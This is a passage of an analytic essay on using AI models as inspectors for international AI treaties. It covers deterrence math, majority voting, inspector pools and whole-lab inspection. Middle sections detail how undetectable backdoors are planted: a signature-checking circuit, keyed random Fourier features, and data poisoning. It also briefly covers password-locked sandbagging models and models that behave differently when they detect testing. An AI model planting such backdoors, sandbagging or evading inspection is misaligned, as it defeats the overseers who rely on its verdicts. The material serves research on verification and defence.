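Baker and colleagues argue that publishing the details of an inspection system lets outsiders stress-test it and can help both sides trust it. But publication also helps a prover find ways to deceive the system, especially if there was no time to make it airtight first. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret, so that a prover has to fear checks it doesn't know about as well as those it does. For example, a sealed processor could run the verifier's secret questions on the prover's model. The prover couldn't read the questions, but it could confirm that only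 "pass" or "fail" comes out. An openly approved program could also limit what the questions do, for example by letting them run the model but not read its individual weights.

A trained inspector is harder to divide in this way. Withholding the weights would keep the prover from rehearsing adversarial inputs, but it would also keep the prover from checking for a backdoor.

### Who supplied inspectors in the past

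Most states have avoided sharing an inspector by sending their own people. A database at Uppsala University covers 99 verification arrangements in just over 30 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%. These two kinds of institution handled nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which check a suspected violation.

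Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, explain the difference partly by the number of states involved. Mutual inspection is manageable between two states but hard to organise among a hundred. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They propose a new international inspectorate for AI, in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. States have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

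Two states inspecting each other could each bring their own model, as states have done with human inspectors. A host can search a human inspector's luggage, control where the inspector goes, and watch every measurement, but if it watched a secret model reason about its files, it would learn how to deceive the model. A neutral body would have the same difficulty, and Baker and colleagues add that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

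Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have barely changed since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Rivals that spent two years negotiating over one model might have to start again as soon as they approved it.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the suspicious state cannot rely on testing the model alone. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

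Their first construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Applied to an inspector, it would work like this:

1. The builder trains an ordinary inspector and adds a small circuit that contains the public key.
2. The circuit treats one part of each input as a possible signature of the rest.
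3. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the inspector and gives the verdict the builder wants. Otherwise the inspector answers normally.

A common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long, or 128 hexadecimal characters. Computer logs contain many strings like that, so one more would not stand out. A tester who can only submit records and read the verdicts would have to forge a signature to find any difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

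Someone who can read the weights might notice the extra circuit, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They still couldn't use the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. Seeing one doctored record wouldn't help either, because its signature is valid only for that record.

Further training by the other state might not remove the backdoor. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is always zero, which means ordinary training no longer changes it.

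### Hiding it from someone with the weights

Their second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which decides between two answers by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, and gᵢ · x multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in gᵢ and adds the results. The developer draws the weights in gᵢ at random from a normal distribution, draws bᵢ at random too, and then trains only the wᵢ.

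A malicious developer chooses a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns that have no effect. Suppose one feature's total is 0.10, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total becomes 3.60 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the result changes from "violation" to "compliant".

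The doctored weights look like ordinary random numbers except along one secret direction, where they bunch into evenly spaced layers. Finding that direction means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Researchers have proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers also relies on lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another simple network, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

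In both cases the developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Therefore, a proof that the developer ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not rule out a backdoor.

This kind of backdoor is easier to steal than the signature-based kind because its key is the same for every input. Anyone who sees a record with and without the key can recover it by subtracting one version from the other.

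Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their first version reversed 87% of answers, and changing one setting raised this to over 99%. A random false key reversed about half, no better than chance. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. But the inputs had at most 128 numbers each, and they did not check whether the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also note that someone who kept logs might notice the same change recurring in many records.

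Another weakness of the lattice construction is that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than those the key provides, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). A prover with the weights would therefore gain little from the key. A backdoor is most useful to a prover when the inspector resists ordinary attacks or the prover doesn't have its weights.

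### From small networks to language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in which the backdoor gives its owner an advantage. The key lets the builder change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, so a record of forbidden work could produce almost the same output as an innocent one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. If the network's first layer compresses its input enough, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from a clean one. But that layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and later layers must roughly preserve distances, which is not how large language models are built.

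Two groups have tested backdoors in image classifiers that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in already trained networks. The backdoors succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues also proved that the backdoor is undetectable, but their proof compares the altered network with a copy of the original with random noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training would not naturally produce such a copy. A rival could reasonably ask why an inspector's weights contained noise.

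Eggen and colleagues instead create a backdoor by amplifying a direction the network has already learned for telling two classes apart. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that nobody can detect it in practice, but have no proof.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a developer can plant undetectable backdoors in general neural networks, under an unusual condition. The developer must obfuscate every model before releasing it, including the honest ones, by rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The proof assumes a powerful form of obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. The paper extends the method to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking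 text, and describes its constructions as purely theoretical. Rivals could rule out this attack by refusing any obfuscated inspector.

Less rigorous backdoors already work in language models. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes one that makes text invisible to a model, which could hide a file from an inspector. Audits that looked only at the model's outputs missed it, but examining every layer revealed faint traces near the start of the network, including in an 80-billion-parameter model. That audit had clean models for comparison, which a suspicious state might not have.

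Nobody has proved that a large language model trained in the usual way can contain a backdoor that is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' strong sense. Nobody knows how to prove that such a model has no backdoor, either.

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is a further problem for trials of a candidate inspector. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but if it worked more carefully, its detection rate would be higher in the trials than at a real site. The states could make the test cases harder to recognise by mixing them with old inspection records.

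### Building the inspector together

If a builder can hide a backdoor in the random numbers, rivals can choose those numbers together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, that the builder prove it drew them properly, or that several parties generate them with a coin-flipping protocol. With two states, the protocol works as follows:

1. Each state picks a long random number and gives the other a commitment to it.
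2. Once both have the commitments, they reveal the numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They add the numbers, and the result becomes the seed for all the randomness in training.

For a single digit, if one state picks 7 and the other picks 5, the total is 12 and they keep the 2. As long as one state chose at random, the other can't steer the result. The state that reveals last could still fake a fault if it dislikes the total, so the agreement would need a penalty for failing to reveal.

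The builder then has to show that it used the seed. A zero-knowledge proof of an entire training run would take far too long for a large model. Instead, the two states could each train the model on their own computers, with the order of every calculation fixed, and then compare hashes of the weights. This would double the computation, but a shared inspector need not be as large as the most capable models.

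The training data would remain a danger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Two states could agree on the code, the seed and every document, and still both train a model with the same backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) seems, from its title, more hopeful about detecting such backdoors. Still, somebody would have to find a few hundred documents among billions. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that verified training works best when the builder supplies only computing power, and is much harder to apply when the builder also supplies expertise, such as choosing the data.

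Rivals could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can work if the trigger is small compared with the noise, but a builder who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser 2024) describes methods for certain mathematical functions. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The user can pick a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first to get f(x). The model never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. There is no similar formula for whether a codebase breaks a treaty.

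### Two models, or five

Each state could supply its own inspector and run it alongside the other's, but a second model from an interested party would add very little. Although the verifier would not have to fear a backdoor in its own model, the states would need a rule for disagreements. If a finding of "violation" requires both models, the prover can supply one that never reports a violation. If either model is enough, the verifier's model determines every outcome, and the prover must again judge whether it can trust that model.

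A reader of the proposal for Auditor-in-a-Box suggested using five models instead, each from an auditing company in a different country. A gate would release only the majority verdict, so three of the companies would have to collude to plant a false verdict or leak a secret. The gate should also hide how the models voted, because the number of votes for "violation" has six possible values, zero to five, and can carry more than twice as much information as the verdict.

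Majority voting greatly reduces accidental errors if the models make their mistakes independently. If each model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant days, a majority of five would catch 99.1% and wrongly flag 0.12%. The 49 false alarms in the earlier example would fall to about one.

A majority vote helps much less against a prover that has all five models. The prover can test 1,000 disguises on them. Even if each model independently catches 90%, about nine disguises will fool a majority, and the prover can submit one of those.

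The models could be kept secret, but a disguise that fools one model often fools others. The table shows the results if a disguise developed on other models has the same, independent chance of fooling each of the five.

| Chance of fooling one model | Chance of fooling at least three of five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |

Having the five models vote helps if disguises transfer between them less than half the time, and hurts if they transfer more often. The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, since developers in different countries train on much of the same public text. A disguise that works on one model might work on all five, and someone who put poisoned documents on the web could affect several models at once.

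### A closed model that answers yes or no

The verifier could keep the weights secret and let the model release only one bit, "compliant" or "violation". The prover would then have no copy to test attacks on and would have to rely on attacks transferring from other models.

The remaining problem is that a verdict might leak information. The same reader gave an example in which the verifier wants to know whether a rival uses a certain training technique, so it secretly instructs the model to raise a false alarm if it does. The prover appeals and shows that the alarm was false, but the verifier has already learned what it wanted. The reader thought this might be acceptable, since each verdict reveals so little.

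The parties could reduce the leak by limiting false alarms. A model that gives one verdict a day can release up to 365 bits a year. If the verifier may raise no more than five false alarms a year, there are about 53 billion ways to place them among the 365 days, which corresponds to about 36 bits. A verifier could still use those 36 bits to answer a few well-chosen questions, such as whether a secret project exists.

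The prover would also want to know that the model isn't biased against it. It could ask to try the model on sample records, but it could also use each trial to test whether a disguise works, so the verifier would allow only a few. The prover would then have little chance of noticing a bias and no chance of finding a backdoor based on signatures.

The verifier could let the prover check the verdicts later. It would commit to the model's weights before the inspection and publish them after retiring the model. The prover could then run the old model on its own records and confirm that it produced the verdicts. This would stop the verifier from inventing a verdict, but the prover might still be unable to tell from the weights why the model reached a verdict.

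### Choosing the inspector last

Keeping the inspector secret matters while the prover can still change its evidence. Once the prover has committed to its evidence, the verifier can publish the inspector without helping the prover disguise the evidence. The states could therefore approve a pool of models in advance, wait until the prover commits, and then use the coin-flipping protocol to pick one as the inspector.

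If the pool contains 20 models and each independently catches 90% of disguises, a prover with copies of all 20 can test 1,000 disguises and keep the best one, which will probably fool about seven models. When the states draw a model at random, that disguise has a 35% chance of passing. Over five inspections, with a new draw each time, a prover using disguises this good has about a 0.5% chance of escaping every time. Against a single inspector that it had a copy of, it could almost certainly escape all five.

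Those odds would discourage a covert adversary, but the calculation also assumes that the models fail independently. A prover could design one disguise against all 20 at once, much as the researchers optimised the toy turtle's surface over many viewpoints. If the models share a weakness, the draw offers no protection against a disguise that exploits it.

Instead of drawing from a pool, the states could train a new inspector after the commitment, using a seed they generate together. The prover couldn't have tested disguises on that model because it didn't exist yet. Retraining is easy for a small classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's and very expensive for a large language model, though the states could briefly train an existing large model further. But the prover would know the training procedure, so it could train its own versions with different seeds and look for a disguise that fools most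 of them.

Existing tests give only a rough idea of how well such disguises would transfer. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained detector still missed many of the disguises designed to fool its predecessor, whereas few of the prompt injections that Anthropic's testers refined on an older model worked on a newer one. The attackers in these tests didn't try to fool a whole family of possible successors, but a prover expecting a late draw would.

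### Reading the records again

Cankaya's proposal to have newer models reread the stored records would also force the prover to choose its disguise before those models are available. If each year's model had an independent 40% chance of detecting the disguise, at least one of three would detect it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

Rereading old records with a later model would also offer some protection against backdoors. A signature that makes the first inspector answer "compliant" should not work on a later model from another builder. Because the prover can no longer alter the old records, the states could also publish the later model in full before using it. They would still have to agree that neither side had built a bias into it, and each rereading would release another verdict.

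It is encouraging that the older human attacks Kurakin and colleagues mention rarely fool recent Gemini models. But developers may have trained those models on similar attacks, and the attacks were planted instructions, which a more capable model can learn to recognise. If a false job description agrees with everything else in the stored records, there may be nothing for a newer model to detect, however capable it is.

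## How many errors can an inspection regime tolerate?

An inspector that misses some violations can still be useful, because the risk of being caught may be enough to deter a government from cheating. How high that risk must be depends on what the government would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have studied this kind of deterrence in joint computations, where parties who distrust each other compute a result from their private data. They usually assume either that a corrupted party follows the protocol or that it may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define a covert adversary between these two, which may break any rule but which honest parties will catch with at least some fixed probability. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, call this probability the deterrence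 factor and note that protocols designed for covert adversaries are much more efficient than those designed for fully malicious ones.

As a formula, the deterrence condition that Cankaya applies to AI treaties is

ε × C > G

where ε is the chance of detection, C is what detection would cost the cheater, and G is the expected gain from cheating. If detection would cost a state three times what it hoped to gain, any chance above one in three should deter it.

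This assumes that the state keeps the gain even when inspectors catch it. Daley warns that this could easily happen, since a regime that discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors catch the run in time to stop it, the state loses the gain as well. The condition then becomes ε × C > (1 − ε) × G, and in the same example a chance of detection above one in four is enough.

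G and C are both hard to estimate. Daley points out that a large enough lead in AI might give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this would estimate G to be so high that no realistic penalty could outweigh it.

Repeated attempts favour the verifier when an adversary must avoid being detected even once, unlike an attacker who doesn't care about discovery and can keep trying after each failure. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, a state that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of being detected at least once.

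### Five thousand records

Suppose that one record in 1,000 at the data centre conceals a violation. The verifier picks 5,000 records at random, and the inspector recognises half of the violations it reads. The chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.92

The inspector has only a 50% chance of catching any one violation, but the sample contains about five, so it has a 92% chance of catching at least one. At that detection rate, a penalty 9% larger than the gain from cheating would deter the state.

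The calculation assumes that the inspector's errors are independent, meaning that missing one violation doesn't make it more likely to miss the next. Random noise in a meter might cause independent errors, but a rehearsed deception causes correlated ones, because the prover can use the same disguise on every record. If the disguise exploits a flaw in the model, it will probably work on all of them. The prover is mainly uncertain whether the real inspector behaves like the copy used for practice, and the answer is the same for all 5,000 records.

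Suppose there is a 90% chance that the disguise works on every record and a 10% chance that it works on none. The chance of detection then can't exceed 10%, no matter how many records the verifier samples. The table compares this with an inspector that misses each violation independently 90% of the time.

| Records sampled | Chance of detection if misses are independent | Chance of detection if the disguise works on every record or none |
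|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The inspector misses nine violations in ten, on average, in both columns, so a laboratory that tried many disguises on one record each would measure a 10% detection rate for both. This is why the rates that researchers have measured for hidden training can't simply go into the sampling formula. Testers would have to try each disguise on many records to see whether the inspector catches every disguise occasionally or a few disguises every time.

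Real deceptions probably fall between the two columns. A disguise might work on ordinary records and fail on unusual ones, in which case a larger sample would help. But a prover with a copy of the inspector could find out which records the disguise fails on and keep its violations out of them.

If the chance of detection is capped at 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. To raise that cap, the verifier has to make the prover beat several different tests, for instance by replacing the inspector or having later models reread the records. If each of ten such changes gave an independent 10% chance of exposing the disguise, the chance of detection would rise to 65%.

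### Five false alarms

The same sample also produces false alarms. Suppose the inspector wrongly flags only 0.1% of compliant records, rather than the 5% in the earlier example. It will still flag about five compliant records in 5,000. If the prover is cheating and the inspector recognises half the violations, it will also flag two or three real ones, for a total of seven or eight alarms. An honest prover would produce eight or more by chance about 13% of the time. The verifier therefore can't tell from the number of alarms whether the prover is cheating, and someone has to investigate each one.

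Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day. At one million a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a day. To limit these to one a year, the inspector could wrongly flag only about one job in 365 million.

The verifier could require stronger evidence before the inspector raises an alarm, but the inspector would then miss more violations. If it recognised 10% of violations instead of 50%, the chance of detection from 5,000 records would fall from 92% to 39%, even if its errors were independent.

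Many false alarms can also share a single cause. An honest operator might adopt a file format that the inspector has never seen and set off hundreds of alarms in a morning. A dishonest operator could switch formats to trigger those alarms deliberately, then start cheating that afternoon. Officials who had investigated hundreds of innocent records would be tempted to dismiss the next alarm.

### Proving who cheated

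An alarm, such as a mismatch between the computers in Cankaya's auditing room, doesn't show what caused it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and warns against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Cryptography has a similar problem. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that under the basic covert model, an honest party who catches a cheat can't prove it to anyone else, such as a judge. The paper proposes a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate to publish. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and a malicious party can't forge one to frame somebody innocent. The paper argues that people would fear public exposure enough for even a small chance of detection to deter them.

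A signed commitment can provide similar proof, since anyone with the log can check it against the commitment. An AI inspector's verdict is much weaker evidence. A signature can prove that the model answered "violation", but the prover can reply that the model was wrong, and other governments can't check without seeing the secret files. If those governments accepted only one such finding in five, a 92% chance of detection would mean an 18% chance of a penalty.

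Even when everyone agrees that a violation happened, it may be unclear whether a cloud company or its customer was responsible, and whether the company acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should normally discover these before foreign inspectors do, so staying silent would bring suspicion on it as well as the company, while reporting the company would keep suspicion mainly on the company. A shared AI inspector would weaken this reasoning, because a government that stayed silent could claim that the company's disguise had fooled it too.

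### What to do after an alarm

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in steps:

1. It asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in past arms control.
2. It investigates the particular site, company or activity more closely, for example by sampling more records and running new tests. The IAEA sometimes responds to an ambiguous finding by having a plant's whole inventory of nuclear material measured again. This is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.
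3. It asks for more intrusive checks. The tests could release more than a yes or no, or people could read the files, starting with the prover's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier's inspectors.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability. Otherwise, a state could commit a serious violation through a series of incidents that each looked ambiguous.

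Daley's suggestions include suspending access to markets the two sides had opened to each other. He also wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, so that an investigation ends before the forbidden model is finished.

A second check can remove most false alarms while reducing detection only modestly. Suppose investigators clear 98% of the innocent records that the inspector flags and confirm 80% of the real violations. False alarms then fall from five per sample to one in every ten samples, and the chance of catching at least one violation falls from 92% to 86%. But the investigators see only the records that the inspector flags, so they will miss any violation that the prover disguises well enough to fool the inspector.

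Whether the remaining errors are tolerable is a political question, as it was in 1963, when Washington and Moscow argued over whether to allow seven inspections or three. Daley writes that politicians would have to decide, among other things, how large a secret training run the regime must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement can treat any remaining doubt as proof that it is unverifiable and demand more access. More access increases the inspected state's fear of espionage, so it offers less, which leaves more doubt. Daley argues that better AI analysis may not end this cycle, because a system that is better at finding violations is also better at working out secrets from the same data.

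### Six layers of evidence

The verifier could instead add evidence that the prover's disguise doesn't affect. Harack and colleagues give the basic calculation. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, and the two are independent, its chance of getting past both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

If every trick that defeats the stronger check also defeats the weaker one, the chance of defeating both is still 5%, and the weaker check adds nothing. With two language models reading the same file, this may be nearly true. A language model and a power meter are less likely to fail together, since a misleading comment in the code doesn't affect the meter.

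Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification and argue that a full version of any one could verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Does it need a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the code and data they used | Possibly, to judge the content of the records |
| Network taps | Separate devices log the data passing between chips | Possibly, to judge the content of the logs |
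| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Possibly, to judge the content of the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | No |
| Interviews | Employees give inconsistent answers or reveal something by accident | No |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | No |

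The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Each layer has to establish whether the chips did the work the prover declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist. A prover will attack wherever detection is least likely, so a regime is about as strong as the weakest of these checks. A state could also commit several smaller violations in different categories that add up to a large one.

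Most of this checking can work without a trained model. Baker and colleagues designed their technical checks on the cautious assumption that neither human nor AI auditors would be available, so fixed programs would have to run them. An AI inspector is mainly needed to judge whether honestly declared work followed a rule that depends on what the content means, such as a ban on helping with fraud.

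For a rule of that kind, the three technical layers may be much less independent than they seem. Signed chip records, network taps and trusted computers could all confirm that a file is genuine, then pass it to the same AI inspector. A file that fools the inspector would defeat all three. Baker and colleagues suggest backup tests that use different test data, but these would help only if the disguise didn't work on them too.

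Employees provide a different kind of evidence, because engineers who create a disguise to fool a model aren't fooled by it themselves. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini credit 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. A state could reduce this to 18% by involving only 20 people.

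The employees' decisions may not be independent either, because one threat can silence the whole team. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can choose loyal staff, keep everyone else ignorant, and threaten potential informers or their families. They think whistleblower programmes could work in fairly open settings, such as academic research, but not in armed forces or secret government projects.

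Fewer people may also know about a violation as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could order someone to remove this training, but then at least one more person would know about the violation.

### Which agreements look verifiable

Harack and colleagues reached fairly optimistic conclusions despite making four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that secret work too.

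| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
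| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Agreements that can be verified today resemble older ones on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, and hardly depend on a trained inspector. The political limits arise because a state that receives knowledge or chips can't easily prove that it won't misuse them.

The "yes" for data centres matters most here, and it depends more on how well the tests work. In the proposed system, commitments fix a record of what the chips did. A neutral data centre that both sides have inspected then runs tests on the real data without revealing it. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years.

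This arrangement could show that the tests ran on the right data, but the verifier could be confident in the result only if the tests were likely to catch a violation. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that methods for testing models, data and plans must "develop enormously" before states can depend on them for high-stakes agreements. A developer could, for example, train a model to perform badly unless a request contains a secret password. A tester without the password would see a weak model that appeared to comply.

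The four pessimistic assumptions do not include a prover that has practised against the tests. Harack and colleagues address that danger by recommending that states keep the content of some tests secret. Their conclusion is therefore stronger for rules that a fixed program can check, such as rules about which model ran or how much computing a training run used, than for rules that need a trained model's judgement.

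### Putting inspectors inside the laboratories

Many of these difficulties come from trying to verify an agreement without revealing secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes accepting much less secrecy. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything.

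The inspectors could first check whether any of the jobs using the most computing power were forbidden research. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision, or on which skills developers may improve after a model's initial training. To look for hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. AI would support the inspectors by searching the companies' data for possible violations and passing them to a person.

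Human inspectors add robustness mainly because a prover can't copy one and test 1,000 disguises on the copy. An inspector who sees an unusual job can ask two engineers about it separately, read the messages they sent that week, and visit the machines. A false job description would then have to match everything the inspector finds. A government could still coach its employees or bribe an inspector, but it would struggle to predict every question.

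Human inspectors can't read everything, though, particularly when AI models write most of a laboratory's code. They would depend on AI to decide what they look at, so a file disguised well enough to fool the AI could escape their attention. AI Frontiers suggests searching with either trusted outside models or the company's own AI agents, but the company could instruct its own agents to overlook something. No one has tested how often such inspectors would catch a company that was trying to deceive them.

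The loss of secrecy is harder to judge. AI Frontiers argues that it would be small because rivals can already steal most of what the inspectors would see. Employees change jobs, discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers. On this view, a state that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway.

The argument is reasonable for research ideas that many employees know, but less convincing for everything else in the logs. Theft is risky and often incomplete, and the victim can improve its security, whereas an official inspector would have broad access every day. Inspectors would also learn things that matter in a war. Daley mentions how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. If the agreement broke down, each side would keep what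 it had learned about the other.

AI Frontiers compares the proposal to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand. Those inspectors could do their job without learning how the warheads worked, and their hosts worked hard to prevent them from finding out. Reading a rival laboratory's code is more like reading a warhead's plans, because it can reveal how the system works.

Harack and colleagues describe a more restricted role for people. A human assessor would work in the neutral data centre, see only files the prover had agreed to show, and send out one bit for each judgement. The assessor might then be banned from working for any government or major AI company for several years or, in the most extreme version, have to live in isolation for years. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. An assessor could usefully judge a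 short document, such as a plan for using a model, but probably couldn't add much to what software finds in a huge training dataset. This arrangement protects far more secrets than whole-lab inspection, but the assessor can't wander around and ask unexpected questions.

### Judge, filter or one signal among several

An AI inspector could decide cases alone, choose which records people examine, or provide one piece of evidence among several. The table uses the numbers from the examples above. An unprepared cheat faces the inspector that recognises half of all violations, while a prepared one has a disguise with a 90% chance of working on every record. In the middle row, people investigate whatever the AI flags and also read 50 random records. In the last row, the other evidence has an independent 30% chance of exposing either cheat.

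| Role of the AI inspector | Chance of detecting an unprepared cheat | Chance of detecting a prepared cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Sole judge | 92% | 10% |
| Filter for human investigators | 87% | 14% |
| One signal alongside other evidence | 94% | 37% |

Human investigators greatly reduce false alarms, but they do little to catch a prepared cheater because a random sample of 50 records has only about a 5% chance of including a violation. They would do better if they could follow other leads, as inspectors in a whole-lab inspection could.

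Most of the 37% comes from the other evidence, which would provide 30% without any AI. The AI inspector is much more useful against a cheat that hasn't prepared, and also forces a serious cheat to prepare. Preparing takes time, computing power and at least a few people, any of which an intelligence agency or a worried colleague might notice.

These advantages depend on how the verifier uses the inspector's verdict. Suppose an informer reports a secret training run, and the verifier drops the matter because the AI inspector answers "compliant". A disguise that fools the inspector then defeats the informer's evidence too, and the 37% falls back to 10%. The parties could avoid this by using the inspector's verdicts only to open investigations, not to close them. They would then need another way to clear an innocent state, and for rules that depend on what the files mean, someone would probably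 have to read them.
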